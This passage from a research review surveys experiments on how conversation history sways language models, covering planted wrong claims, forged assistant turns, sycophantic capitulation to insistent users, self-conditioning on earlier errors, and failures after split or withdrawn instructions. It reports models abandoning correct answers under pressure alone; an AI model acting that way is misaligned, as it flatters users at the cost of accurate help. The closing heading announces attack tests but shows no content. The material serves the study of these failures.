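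The two causes should lead to different mistakes. A reward for agreement should make a model give in to the user's claims, but not particularly to a faulty calculator or its own earlier error. Coherent training histories should make it trust all three. In Kawada and Kellis's tests, models gave up their initial view more readily when a tool contradicted it than when a user did, which a reward for agreement does not easily explain. But coherent data isn't the only other possible explanation, since a model may have learned in training that calculators are usually right.

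Some of the tendency probably comes from pretraining. In the biography experiment, the network learned to copy from its input before it had learned the facts, and Pythia did the same when pretrained on ordinary text. When its input conflicted with its memory, Pythia followed the input early in pretraining and only later moved towards memory. So a model can over-trust its input before it trains on any curated conversation, and chat training then increases or reduces that tendency.

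### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran the direct test, which would train two copies of one model on conversations with the same final questions and target replies but different histories. One copy's histories would all be coherent, while the other's would be a mixture of sound and faulty ones. In the gravel example, both copies would learn to reply "10,000 litres", but the user would give the correct fraction of a third in one history and say a half in the other. The researchers would train both copies only on the final reply, so that neither learned to produce the mistakes in the history.

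Two further versions would help to interpret a difference:

| Version | History before the final question |
|---|---|
| Coherent | Always correct, relevant and the assistant's own |
| Mixed | The same, except that 1%, 5% or 20% of histories contain a false claim, a superseded request, an old task or a forged reply |
| Harmless errors | As many errors as in the mixed version, but on points that do not affect the final reply |
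| No history | None, with all needed information in the final question |

If the harmless errors worked as well as the relevant ones, the benefit would come from noise in general rather than from practice in discounting earlier conversation. The version without a history would show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

The researchers would have to test the model for over-trust before and after training. If over-trust rose after training on coherent histories, the coherent data taught it. If it stayed the same after that training and fell only after training on mixed histories, the coherent data merely failed to remove a habit from pretraining. Either result would support using mixed histories, but only the first would confirm the hypothesis. Experiments that train a model to reply well after a bad history cannot show whether coherent data caused the over-trust unless they also train the model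 on coherent histories for comparison, because the training could work whatever the cause was.

The test questions would have to include cases where the model should follow the earlier conversation, such as the request for litres, because the biography experiment corrected over-trust but also caused over-discounting. The questions should also vary in phrasing and in the source of the error. To distinguish the hypothesised effect from sycophancy, the researchers could then train half of each group further on preferences that reward agreement and the other half on preferences that reward accuracy.

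Holding the final reply constant means that it cannot point out the user's mistake, because it would then make no sense after a history without one. The mixed version would therefore teach the model to disregard the formula silently, which is acceptable for finding the cause of over-trust but not for training a model that people will use.

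## Experiments that plant a wrong claim in the history

Researchers can measure over-trust in a finished model without knowing its training data. They ask the same question with and without an error planted in the conversation history, and compare the answers. The error can come from the user or the assistant, and can appear once or many times.

### One question, two histories

If the error comes from the user, the gravel question might end with "I think the answer is 15,000 litres". If it comes from the assistant, the history shows the user asking the question and the assistant answering 15,000, and then the user asks again. The researchers write the assistant's wrong answer themselves and give it the assistant's role marker.

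A model may also change its answer just because someone asks twice. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore compared each conversation with a copy that lacked only the user's objection. If rᵢ is the share of replays in which the model drops its earlier answer to question i, the effect of an objection over N questions is

effect = (1/N) × Σ [rᵢ(with the objection) − rᵢ(without it)]

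The subtraction matters, because on some arithmetic problems Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers with no objection at all.

### Wrong answers in mathematics, code and opinion

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) ran the widest set of these tests in *Pigeonholing*, their word for a model getting stuck on an answer in its history. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, all weaker than today's best, on ten tasks. They planted the model's own most common mistake when a question had many possible answers, and a random wrong option in multiple-choice tests.

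One task had 43 questions about how shapes intersect and which way they face. Each model answered every question 50 times.

| Model | Accuracy without an error | After two wrong assistant replies | After one wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

Nam and colleagues report that models lost an average of 37% of their starting accuracy from the assistant's errors and 39% from the user's. These losses are about 20 and 22 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 withstood the assistant's errors better than the average suggests.

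In coding, accuracy fell by 36% on average after five wrong solutions from the assistant, and by 45% after one from the user. But for each model, the researchers had chosen 50 problems that it failed on its first try. The result therefore shows how much a wrong solution lowers a model's chances of solving problems it finds hard, but gives little evidence about programs it can normally write. The scores also can't be compared between models, because each had its own set of problems.

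To test opinions, the researchers used 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to track their employees, and let the models answer only yes or no. Without a planted view, the models changed their usual answer less than 5% of the time. This rose to 28% when the opposite view appeared as the assistant's earlier reply, and to 18% when the user stated it.

The assistant's view appeared twice in these histories and the user's only once, so the gap in flip rates doesn't establish that models defer more to themselves than to users. The gap also varied by model. GPT-4.1 flipped about equally often in both cases (21% and 20%), while Gemini flipped 23% of the time after the assistant's replies and 9% after the user's statement. On the spatial questions, Sonnet 4.6 lost three times as much accuracy after the user's single suggestion as after the assistant's two errors.

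Newer models also stick to planted replies when nobody argues with them. Huang and Zhang asked frontier models whether the actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong or acceptable. For stories where a model's verdict varied, they planted the verdict it gave less often and asked again. The models returned to their usual verdict about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the planted reply, and about 40% as often when the planted reply also gave reasons.

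A planted answer can influence a model in this way even if it is correct. Nam and colleagues showed the three larger models unusual but working solutions to five programming problems. The models' code then followed the same approach in 28 of 50 attempts on average when the solution came from the user, and in 20 of 50 when it came from the assistant. (The paper's text gives these counts as percentages.) Without a planted solution, the average was about 2 in 50. On open-ended questions from one collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally gave 49 different responses in 50 attempts, but only 8 after a history with five copies of one of its own responses. The number of different responses from GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

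### From one error to five

Nam and colleagues varied the number of planted errors most thoroughly in three small models. The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and social reasoning.

| Wrong assistant replies in the history | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 41.2% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 48.1% | 24.2% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 21.8% | 55.4% |
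| 3 | 41.4% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 15.7% | 49.3% |

The first error lowered scores by 6 to 17 points, and four repeats of it together lowered them by another 8 to 10. Each repeat did less damage than the first error, but the repeats deserved almost no weight because they were only copies. If anything, they were a reason to doubt the answer, since a user who keeps asking the same question is probably dissatisfied with it.

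The models mostly failed by copying the planted error. On difficult science questions with four options, a model that ignored the planted error would choose it in about a third of its wrong answers. After ten repeats, the planted option made up between 75% and 99% of the wrong answers in all seven open models. The models' answers also became more uniform, whether the planted answer was wrong or correct, so a model's consistency after a long history is poor evidence that it is right.

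Some of the largest losses came from tests that gave the models no room to reason. On questions about people's motives, with a limit of 16 tokens per answer, one planted error reduced Gemma's score from 38% to 0.3%. On two knowledge and science tests with a limit of 2,048 tokens, five errors lowered Qwen3 4B's scores by only about 2 points. But the higher limit did not always prevent large losses, and on the difficult science questions Qwen3 4B's score still fell from 41% to 15%.

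Nam and colleagues tested whether models resist planted errors better on questions they can answer reliably, by correlating each model's accuracy on a question before and after the error was planted. For GPT-4.1 the correlation was only 0.13 with the assistant's errors and 0.22 with the user's, and in the open models it mostly weakened as errors accumulated. Nam and colleagues conclude that initial competence offers little protection. The correlations for the two stronger models, 0.73 and 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 and 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6, don't support that conclusion.

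### Users who insist

Real users often argue their case over several messages, and benchmarks of multi-turn sycophancy imitate this. In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested 17 models in scripted debates and found that they conformed more as the user kept pressing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three small open models also yielded more often to a wrong opinion given over several rounds than to one stated once.

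*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) replaced the script with a second language model that plays the user and reacts to the assistant's replies. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies. In one, a user anxious about a performance review tries to get help manipulating test data. A judge model then reads each conversation and marks whether the assistant gave in without good reason, praised the user too much or handled evidence unfairly.

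Eight recent models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. GPT-6 Astra failed 27%. The most common fault was abandoning a sound position under pressure alone, which happened in a third of conversations on average.

Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. If failures were spread evenly across the five replies, 80% would come after the first, and the simulated user also follows a plan to increase pressure over the conversation. The 94% figure is good evidence that single-message tests miss most of these failures, but weaker evidence that a longer history by itself makes a model more compliant. The failure rates are higher than everyday use would produce, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one a test model had failed.

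An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the rate of sycophancy failures to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it also led Gemini to over-discount, ignoring or misrepresenting what users had said about their feelings and circumstances in 42% of the 110 scenarios that tested for this, up from 5.5%. A more balanced instruction avoided this problem but reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures only to 25%. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

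The wording of an objection can change which model looks most sycophantic. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, some users stated the opposite verdict and others only disputed the model's answer. A stated opinion raised GPT-5 Mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, while a mild dispute raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for a stated opinion and 22 for a dispute. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost uncorrelated. Neither kind had a measurable effect on Claude Opus 5.

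Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a related problem in SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, who had reported that models give in more when the user objects before the model answers than after. But SycEval's weaker objections named a specific answer only when they came before the model's answer. Gupta and colleagues retested three small open models with objections that named an answer in both positions. Naming an answer made the models follow the user 14 to 49 points more often. When both objections named an answer, the result reversed in three of five comparisons, with models giving in more after they had answered.

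### Mistakes in the model's own record

On a long task, the planted claim may be one of dozens of earlier results. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task in which each step is easy. The model receives a table that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common words. Each user message then names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If S is the total and D(k) the number for word k, then at turn t

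S(t) = S(t−1) + D(k)

The researchers score each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was right, so one early mistake doesn't make every later answer count as wrong.

If a model got each step right 99% of the time regardless of what came before, it would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3 32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below half within 15 turns because its accuracy per step dropped as the conversation went on.

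A longer input could lower a model's accuracy even if every earlier answer were right. To isolate the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the assistant's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length, and the largest, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

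The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the record is evidence that the assistant replying is a careless one.

A model can also carry forward a wrong value without making any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B process a series of records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then raised one number in the conversation history by ten, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run. This is a small study of one model, but it shows that a model can complete a run without errors by copying the previous line and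 adding one.

### Does reasoning first help?

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on did not self-condition. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, which they learned to do through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers did not remove it completely, but deleting the earlier turns helped.

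The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to solve the task rather than continue the text, and the software removes earlier reasoning from the history, which may make each turn more independent. When they read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers. The task is easy to solve without those answers because the table and all the words are still in the conversation.

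Reasoning models do worse on other tests. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five of these models questions about images. When a model answered correctly, a follow-up message proposed a wrong answer and asked it to reconsider. Grok 4.2 Reasoning switched to the wrong answer 11% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and Mistral Small 4 54%. On average, models switched more often when the message just stated the wrong answer than when it claimed authority or said that others agreed.

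The user's claim often changed the reasoning itself. When Islam and colleagues gave the models back their own reasoning, written without pressure, 79% of the swayed answers to mathematics questions became correct again. So reasoning protects a model only if the claim doesn't influence that reasoning. In the running-sum task the model could ignore its earlier answers, but a user who asks it to reconsider makes the wrong claim the main subject of the new question.

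The experiments differ in more than whether the error is the user's or the model's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, yet errors planted in the assistant's turns reduced its accuracy on spatial questions from 65% to 38%. Nam and colleagues limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few for some problems.

### Beliefs after a debate or a long read

Histories can also influence a model without containing a specific error. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. Some of the discussions were debates, in which two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%.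 When the other model set out to persuade it with information, GPT-5 changed its position in 73% of cases.

Reading had smaller effects. Models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its position on 27% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the models searched for material themselves, Grok 4 changed its position on 11% and GPT-5 on 2%.

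Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. GPT-5's 2% suggests that this variation is small on the political questions, so it probably doesn't explain the effect of reading. Answers to the moral dilemmas may vary more, and the 2% doesn't apply to them.

Geng and colleagues also had the models choose actions that implied a position. Over ten rounds of persuasion, stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while the actions kept changing. An evaluator who asked only for stated positions would therefore underestimate the effect of the later rounds. But a changed position is not always a sign of over-trust, since a good argument is a reason to change position.

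### When the user may know better

A model that gives in to a user may be acting sensibly, because users are sometimes right. Its score in these experiments can't reflect that, because the planted claim is nearly always wrong and every concession counts as a failure.

The formula from the section on training data shows when it makes sense for a model to defer to the user. Suppose half of the answers that users suggest are correct, and that users and models make mistakes independently. When the two disagree, the odds that the model is right are q/(1 − q), where q is its accuracy. On the spatial questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy of 46% gives odds of 0.8 to 1, so following the user would be reasonable on average. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 85% gives odds of about 5.5 to 1, so its loss of 16 points is harder to defend.

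A sensible model would also yield mostly where it is unsure. Huang and Zhang measured uncertainty by asking each question up to 21 times without pressure. An opposing opinion moved the models about 40 points more on stories where their verdicts had been divided than on stories where their verdicts had all agreed, which supports the objection. But for the three models that opinions swayed most, about half of the total effect came from stories where their verdicts had all agreed, because there were so many of those stories.

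If pushback makes a model reconsider, it should also help the model correct its mistakes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested this by applying the same pushback to right and wrong answers. The two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because there are more wrong answers to switch to than right ones. Even so, on questions with four options, a model that switched at random 42% of the time would correct a wrong answer 14% of the time, so these models gained little from reconsidering.

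Larger models are more varied. On arithmetic, where the right answer is known, Huang and Zhang found one model that redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, and another that dropped correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would not distinguish the two. Pulipaka and colleagues score the two kinds of change separately. One rule forbids yielding to pressure alone, and another requires the model to change its view when the user brings new evidence. None of the eight models broke the second rule, even when told to put accuracy first, so at least in those scenarios, the models could resist pressure and still respond to evidence.

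The objection is much weaker when the error appears as the assistant's own reply. A user may have measured the gravel heap or read a better textbook, but the assistant's earlier answer adds no evidence. In the spatial tests, that answer was only a number, with no calculation to reuse.

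## Experiments with late information, corrections and changes of task

A conversation can mislead a model even if it contains no false statements. The user may mention an important detail late, withdraw a request or move on to another task. The earlier turns are then incomplete, out of date or irrelevant, and the model has to work out how much of them still applies.

### One instruction in several messages

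In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models handle well in a single message and spread the same information over several messages. Performance dropped sharply, an effect they call getting lost in conversation.

The researchers took complete instructions from existing tests and had a language model split each one into segments, reworded as things a user might say. The first segment states the overall goal. Each of the others adds one detail, and these can come in any order. To check that the segments still contained the whole task, they joined them into one message, both in order and shuffled, and discarded any instruction if this lowered the score by more than a fifth. They reviewed the remaining instructions by hand.

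In the experiment, GPT-4o mini plays the user. It sees all the pieces of the instruction and reveals at most one per message, choosing one that fits the assistant's last reply. Whenever a reply contains a complete answer, the software scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, and the best answer counts. The assistant may therefore get several attempts, but only one when the whole instruction arrives at once.

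The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 90 to 120 instructions per task and ran each instruction ten times.

Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces. The average loss was 39% of the single-message score, and individual models lost between 34% and 50%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much as the others. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores out of 100:

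| Task | Original instruction | Pieces joined in one message | Pieces spread over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The middle column controls for the rewording. Across all models, scores with the joined pieces were 95% of the original, so most of the loss comes from spreading the pieces over a conversation.

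In an experiment that divided 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces, each sent in a separate message, GPT-4o's results became much more erratic with as few as two pieces. Performance did not drop on a seventh task, translating a document two sentences at a time. New sentences leave the earlier translation unchanged, whereas a new requirement in a programming task can change the whole program.

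### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. If S is the set of scores from ten runs of one instruction, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is roughly a model's score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. When the information came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, averaged over instructions. Good and bad runs of the same instruction then differed by about 50 points. The researchers conclude that models mostly keep their ability but become less consistent.

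That conclusion depends partly on the scoring. Four of the six tasks score every answer as either 0 or 100. On those tasks, a model that solves a problem in seven runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in three, so the two measures show that a model can still succeed but not how often it does. A fall from ten successes to three would count entirely as lost reliability.

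Making token selection less random does not solve the problem. At the lowest randomness setting, the unreliability of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell to 3 and 7 points on complete instructions, but stayed at about 30 in conversations. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Andrew's pastries

Laban and colleagues print one failed conversation in full. The user first asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, without saying what the pastries are. The model invents four kinds, including a 250-calorie chocolate croissant, and starts calculating instead of asking.

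The user then says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls, and the model adds them to its list as a fifth kind, guessing 85 calories each. The next message mentions 300 mini blueberry muffins, which become a sixth kind. When the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, the model also updates the calorie counts of the pastries it invented.

The last two messages give 600 calories for a normal cinnamon roll and 450 for a normal muffin. The model correctly works out 200 × 200 = 40,000 calories for the rolls, then 300 × 150 = 45,000 for the muffins in its next reply. It gives 45,000 as its final answer instead of the correct total, 85,000.

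The researchers think the invented pastries needlessly complicated the conversation and distracted the model from the original question. However, the invented numbers do not appear in the final answer. Another possible explanation is that the model responded only to the latest message, without accounting for the request for a total in the first.

The larger pattern supports their reading but doesn't prove it. In the Python and mathematics tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. The problems that models answer early may differ from those where they wait, so answering early may not explain the whole difference. The answers also grew over the conversation. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions, which suggests that the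 models kept parts of earlier drafts they no longer needed.

The researchers ran two further conditions, with two models on four tasks, that better test the history's influence. In one, the user ends the conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong and restating every piece. In the other, every message repeats all the pieces given so far.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
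| Pieces joined in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| Pieces spread over a conversation | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| The same, with all pieces restated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| The same, with earlier pieces repeated in every message | 65.3% | 61.8% |

The restatement puts everything the model needs in the final message, and the model has already had other attempts. If the earlier turns did no harm, it should do at least as well as with the joined pieces. The remaining gaps of 14 and 18 points are therefore good evidence that the history itself lowers performance. GPT-4o's average rose by only one point when the model was told in the system message that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions.

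### The dispute over the cause

Laban and colleagues think models get lost in multi-turn conversations because they answer prematurely and then rely too much on those answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume. They consider an early guess sensible for a model trained to be helpful, since many users would rather have a provisional answer than a list of questions. But the model guesses what an average user would want, and the simulated user rarely corrects it. The model may then take the next fragment as confirmation that it guessed right.

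They express this by dividing the task into working out what the user wants and doing it:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum covers every intent the user might have. Liu and colleagues argue that a conversation damages the second factor but leaves the first largely intact. They also argue that larger models or better training alone cannot fix this, because the information needed to identify the intent is missing.

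To test their account, they put a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following a short list of rules. Another model derives these rules by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions behind them, and five examples per task are enough. The assistant then answers the rewritten request. They used four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, with the pieces in a logical order.

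| Model | Complete instruction | Conversation | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The paper gives GPT-5.2's average with complete instructions as 92.7%, but the model's four task scores average 91.1%. Rewriting recovered about three fifths of the loss in each model. For GPT-4o mini, a plain summary of the conversation (54.7%) and a system that stores facts about the user (56.5%) each recovered very little, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

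But the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. The assistant sees only the rewritten request, so it can no longer rely on its own earlier answers. If those answers were the cause, removing them would help just as much as clarifying the user's intent. One of the rules the system produced even requires the mediator to take its values only from the user, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples".

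The formula has a similar weakness. It assumes that the conversation affects the reply only through the model's idea of what the user wants. A model that understood the request perfectly but copied a faulty line from its first draft would break this assumption. Laban and colleagues describe this kind of failure.

I find the claim about missing information the weakest part of the argument. By the last message, the user has supplied everything that was missing at the start, and models do well when they get the same information all at once. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training a model on its own single-message behaviour largely closes the gap, so training seems able to do what Liu and colleagues say it cannot.

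### Removing only the assistant's words

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the causes in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They gave five models the split instructions, then replayed the same user messages, still in fragments, with every earlier assistant reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". If the model's own replies caused the whole loss, this should have recovered most of it.

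On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, while splitting the instructions had lowered scores by about 0.19 on average. The average gain was small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. Scores for tool calls rose by 0.223, but scores for Python functions fell by 0.133. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

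An earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping, which may explain why removing it hurt performance. In tool calls, a wrong early guess may do more harm. Padding the neutral replies to the length of the originals gave nearly the same result in a subset of 264 conversations, so the gains did not come from shorter input.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the complete instruction. On average, 32% of the replacements improved the final answer, 58% made no difference and 11% made it worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation did not predict the effect of replacing it. Some of the improvements are probably due to chance, since the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. When they ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times, 43 gave the same kind of result each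 time.

Both sides of the dispute are partly right. The tool calls and the restatement test suggest that the model's own replies can do harm, but most of the average loss remains when they are removed. A model that ignored all its earlier replies would also lose the useful work in them.

Newer models still get lost, though somewhat less. The loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

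### After a change of task

When an instruction is split across several messages, the final answer depends on all of them. After a real change of task, the earlier turns may be irrelevant, in which case they can only distract the model. Deleting them or starting a new conversation would prevent this.

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this effect. It used five datasets: news summaries, algebra questions, questions about tweets, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and questions on human ageing. The history contained several exchanges from one dataset, with correct answers, and the final question came from another. The study compared accuracy with the no-history baseline across 15 such switches. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on algebra questions after six exchanges from another dataset.

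| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |
| Film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |

Most switches to algebra lowered the models' performance, but switches to film reviews hardly affected it. The largest loss on film reviews was 5%, when Llama switched from algebra. Some of the figures are very uncertain, and GPT-3.5's losses on algebra are about as large as their margins of error.

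Accuracy needs a known right answer, so Gupta and colleagues also proposed a measure that works without one. If q is the new question, h the history and r* the reply the model finds most probable without the history, then

sensitivity = average of log [ P(r* | q) / P(r* | h, q) ]

A value of 0 means the history doesn't change the probability of that reply, and a positive value means the history makes the reply less likely. When film reviews preceded algebra, Llama scored 9.9 and Mistral scored 0.8. But Llama scored 31.5 when the earlier questions were also algebra, although its accuracy fell by only 1.4%. The measure therefore shows how much the history changes a reply, and a high value doesn't necessarily mean the reply got worse.

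*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) compares a history from a different task with a history from the same task, in models that also process images. A history from the same task can help by providing examples. A loss on this measure may only mean that the help is gone, so a no-history baseline is better for finding over-trust.

### Noticing a new topic

A model has to notice that the user has changed topic before it can discount the old one. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined the openings of unrelated conversations and asked ten models whether each user message began a new topic and which earlier turns were relevant to it. No earlier turn is relevant when the topic changes, so they counted how often a model listed any at those points.

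In conversations made of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B listed old turns at 88% of the topic changes, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so at less than 1%. Casual chat was harder, with rates of 4% for GPT-4o, 5% for Gemini, 11% for Claude, 31% for o3 and 100% for GPT-4o mini. A phrase announcing the change reduced o3's rate to 18%. For most models, topic changes were also harder to recognise later in the conversation.

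Some models recognised the new topic but still listed turns from the old one. A low rate does not show that a model can recognise a new topic, because a model that never listed any earlier turn would get a perfect score. Phi-4 came close to a perfect score on the factual questions, with a rate of 0.2%, although it was poor at telling new topics from old ones.

Sinha and colleagues asked the models to label turns, not to reply to the user, so some of the errors may not lead to bad replies. *CompCQR* (2026) tested conversational search and found that GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better after a topic change than before one, while Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse.

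### Withdrawn and revised instructions

Deleting the history works poorly when the user changes only part of a request. Suppose a user asks for a summary in bullet points, later sets a limit of 100 words, and then withdraws the request for bullet points. The model has to stop using bullet points but keep to the limit. It needs the earlier messages to determine which instructions still apply, and it would break the limit if it disregarded them all.

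Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, used programming tasks to test whether models still follow a request after the user withdraws it. The user asks for extra functions that are empty and easy to add, and later withdraws the request for one. Zhu calls it revocation inertia when the model includes that function anyway. The small model Qwen3 8B did so in 1% of cases when the user had asked for two extra functions, 24% with five and 40% with eight.

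The conversations contained only user messages before the final program, so the model had no earlier program of its own to copy. The withdrawn function was one of several similar ones, and the model may have continued the pattern. The problem appeared immediately after the withdrawal and did not grow as more turns followed. Two stronger models, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included the withdrawn function in about 600 attempts each.

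Zhu then compared several remedies for the small model:

| What the model received | Withdrawn function still present |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a one-sentence note about the withdrawal | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a note with a positive replacement | 4.7% |
| Only a list of the requirements still in force | 0% |

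The list worked best, but the test software could not read the format of 6% of the programs written from it, compared with 0.2% of those written from the conversation alone.

Reminding a model of what it should no longer do can also make it more likely to do it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tests rules about form, such as writing in capitals or staying under a word limit, in conversations where the user adds, changes and withdraws them over four to eight turns. Llama 3.1 8B followed withdrawn rules 13% of the time. When the researchers gave it a correct list of the current rules, plus the withdrawn ones under the heading "do not follow", the rate rose to 38%. With a list of only the current rules, it was 15%.

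The last figure seems to contradict Zhu's result, where such a list solved the problem. One possible reason is that Zhu's list replaced the conversation, so the model had no old request to act on. In Varshney and Yadav's conversations, the model replies at every turn, and its earlier replies in the old format may have led it to keep using that format. Dokme and Heck found that a replaced value still influences a model, which suggests that the old request could too.

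Training a model to follow rules better doesn't solve the problem either. When Varshney and Yadav trained Llama to follow rules in single messages, it followed current rules more often (85% of the time, up from 80%) but also withdrawn ones (16%, up from 13%). They then trained it to list the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. On familiar kinds of rule, its lists were right 92% of the time, yet it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before training. The rate fell below its original level only after they trained the model on pairs of replies, only one of which followed a withdrawn rule.

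Models may adapt more easily when every instruction is replaced at once than when only a few change. In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (2026), models followed their instructions less accurately over time. Replacing all the instructions midway brought accuracy back to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster than before.

Stronger models may drop an old requirement and still leave traces of it. In *AFVE-Bench*, Chu (2026) asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5, to write a document from one point of view and then revise it to take another. In one example, the revised guide for programmers was supposed to describe a new login method, but it begins by contrasting that method with the old one. Human annotators found traces of the abandoned approach in 26% of all revised documents and in 20% of those that had fully adopted the new approach. In the latter group, most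 of the traces were contrasts of this kind.

A test that checked only for the new approach would miss this fault. Whether the model should mention the old approach also depends on what the user asked for. In the gravel conversation, the model should mention that the old formula was wrong, because the user may still believe it, but in a finished guide, a similar remark would puzzle readers who never saw the earlier draft.

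## Attack tests: harmful examples, gradual escalation and forged turns

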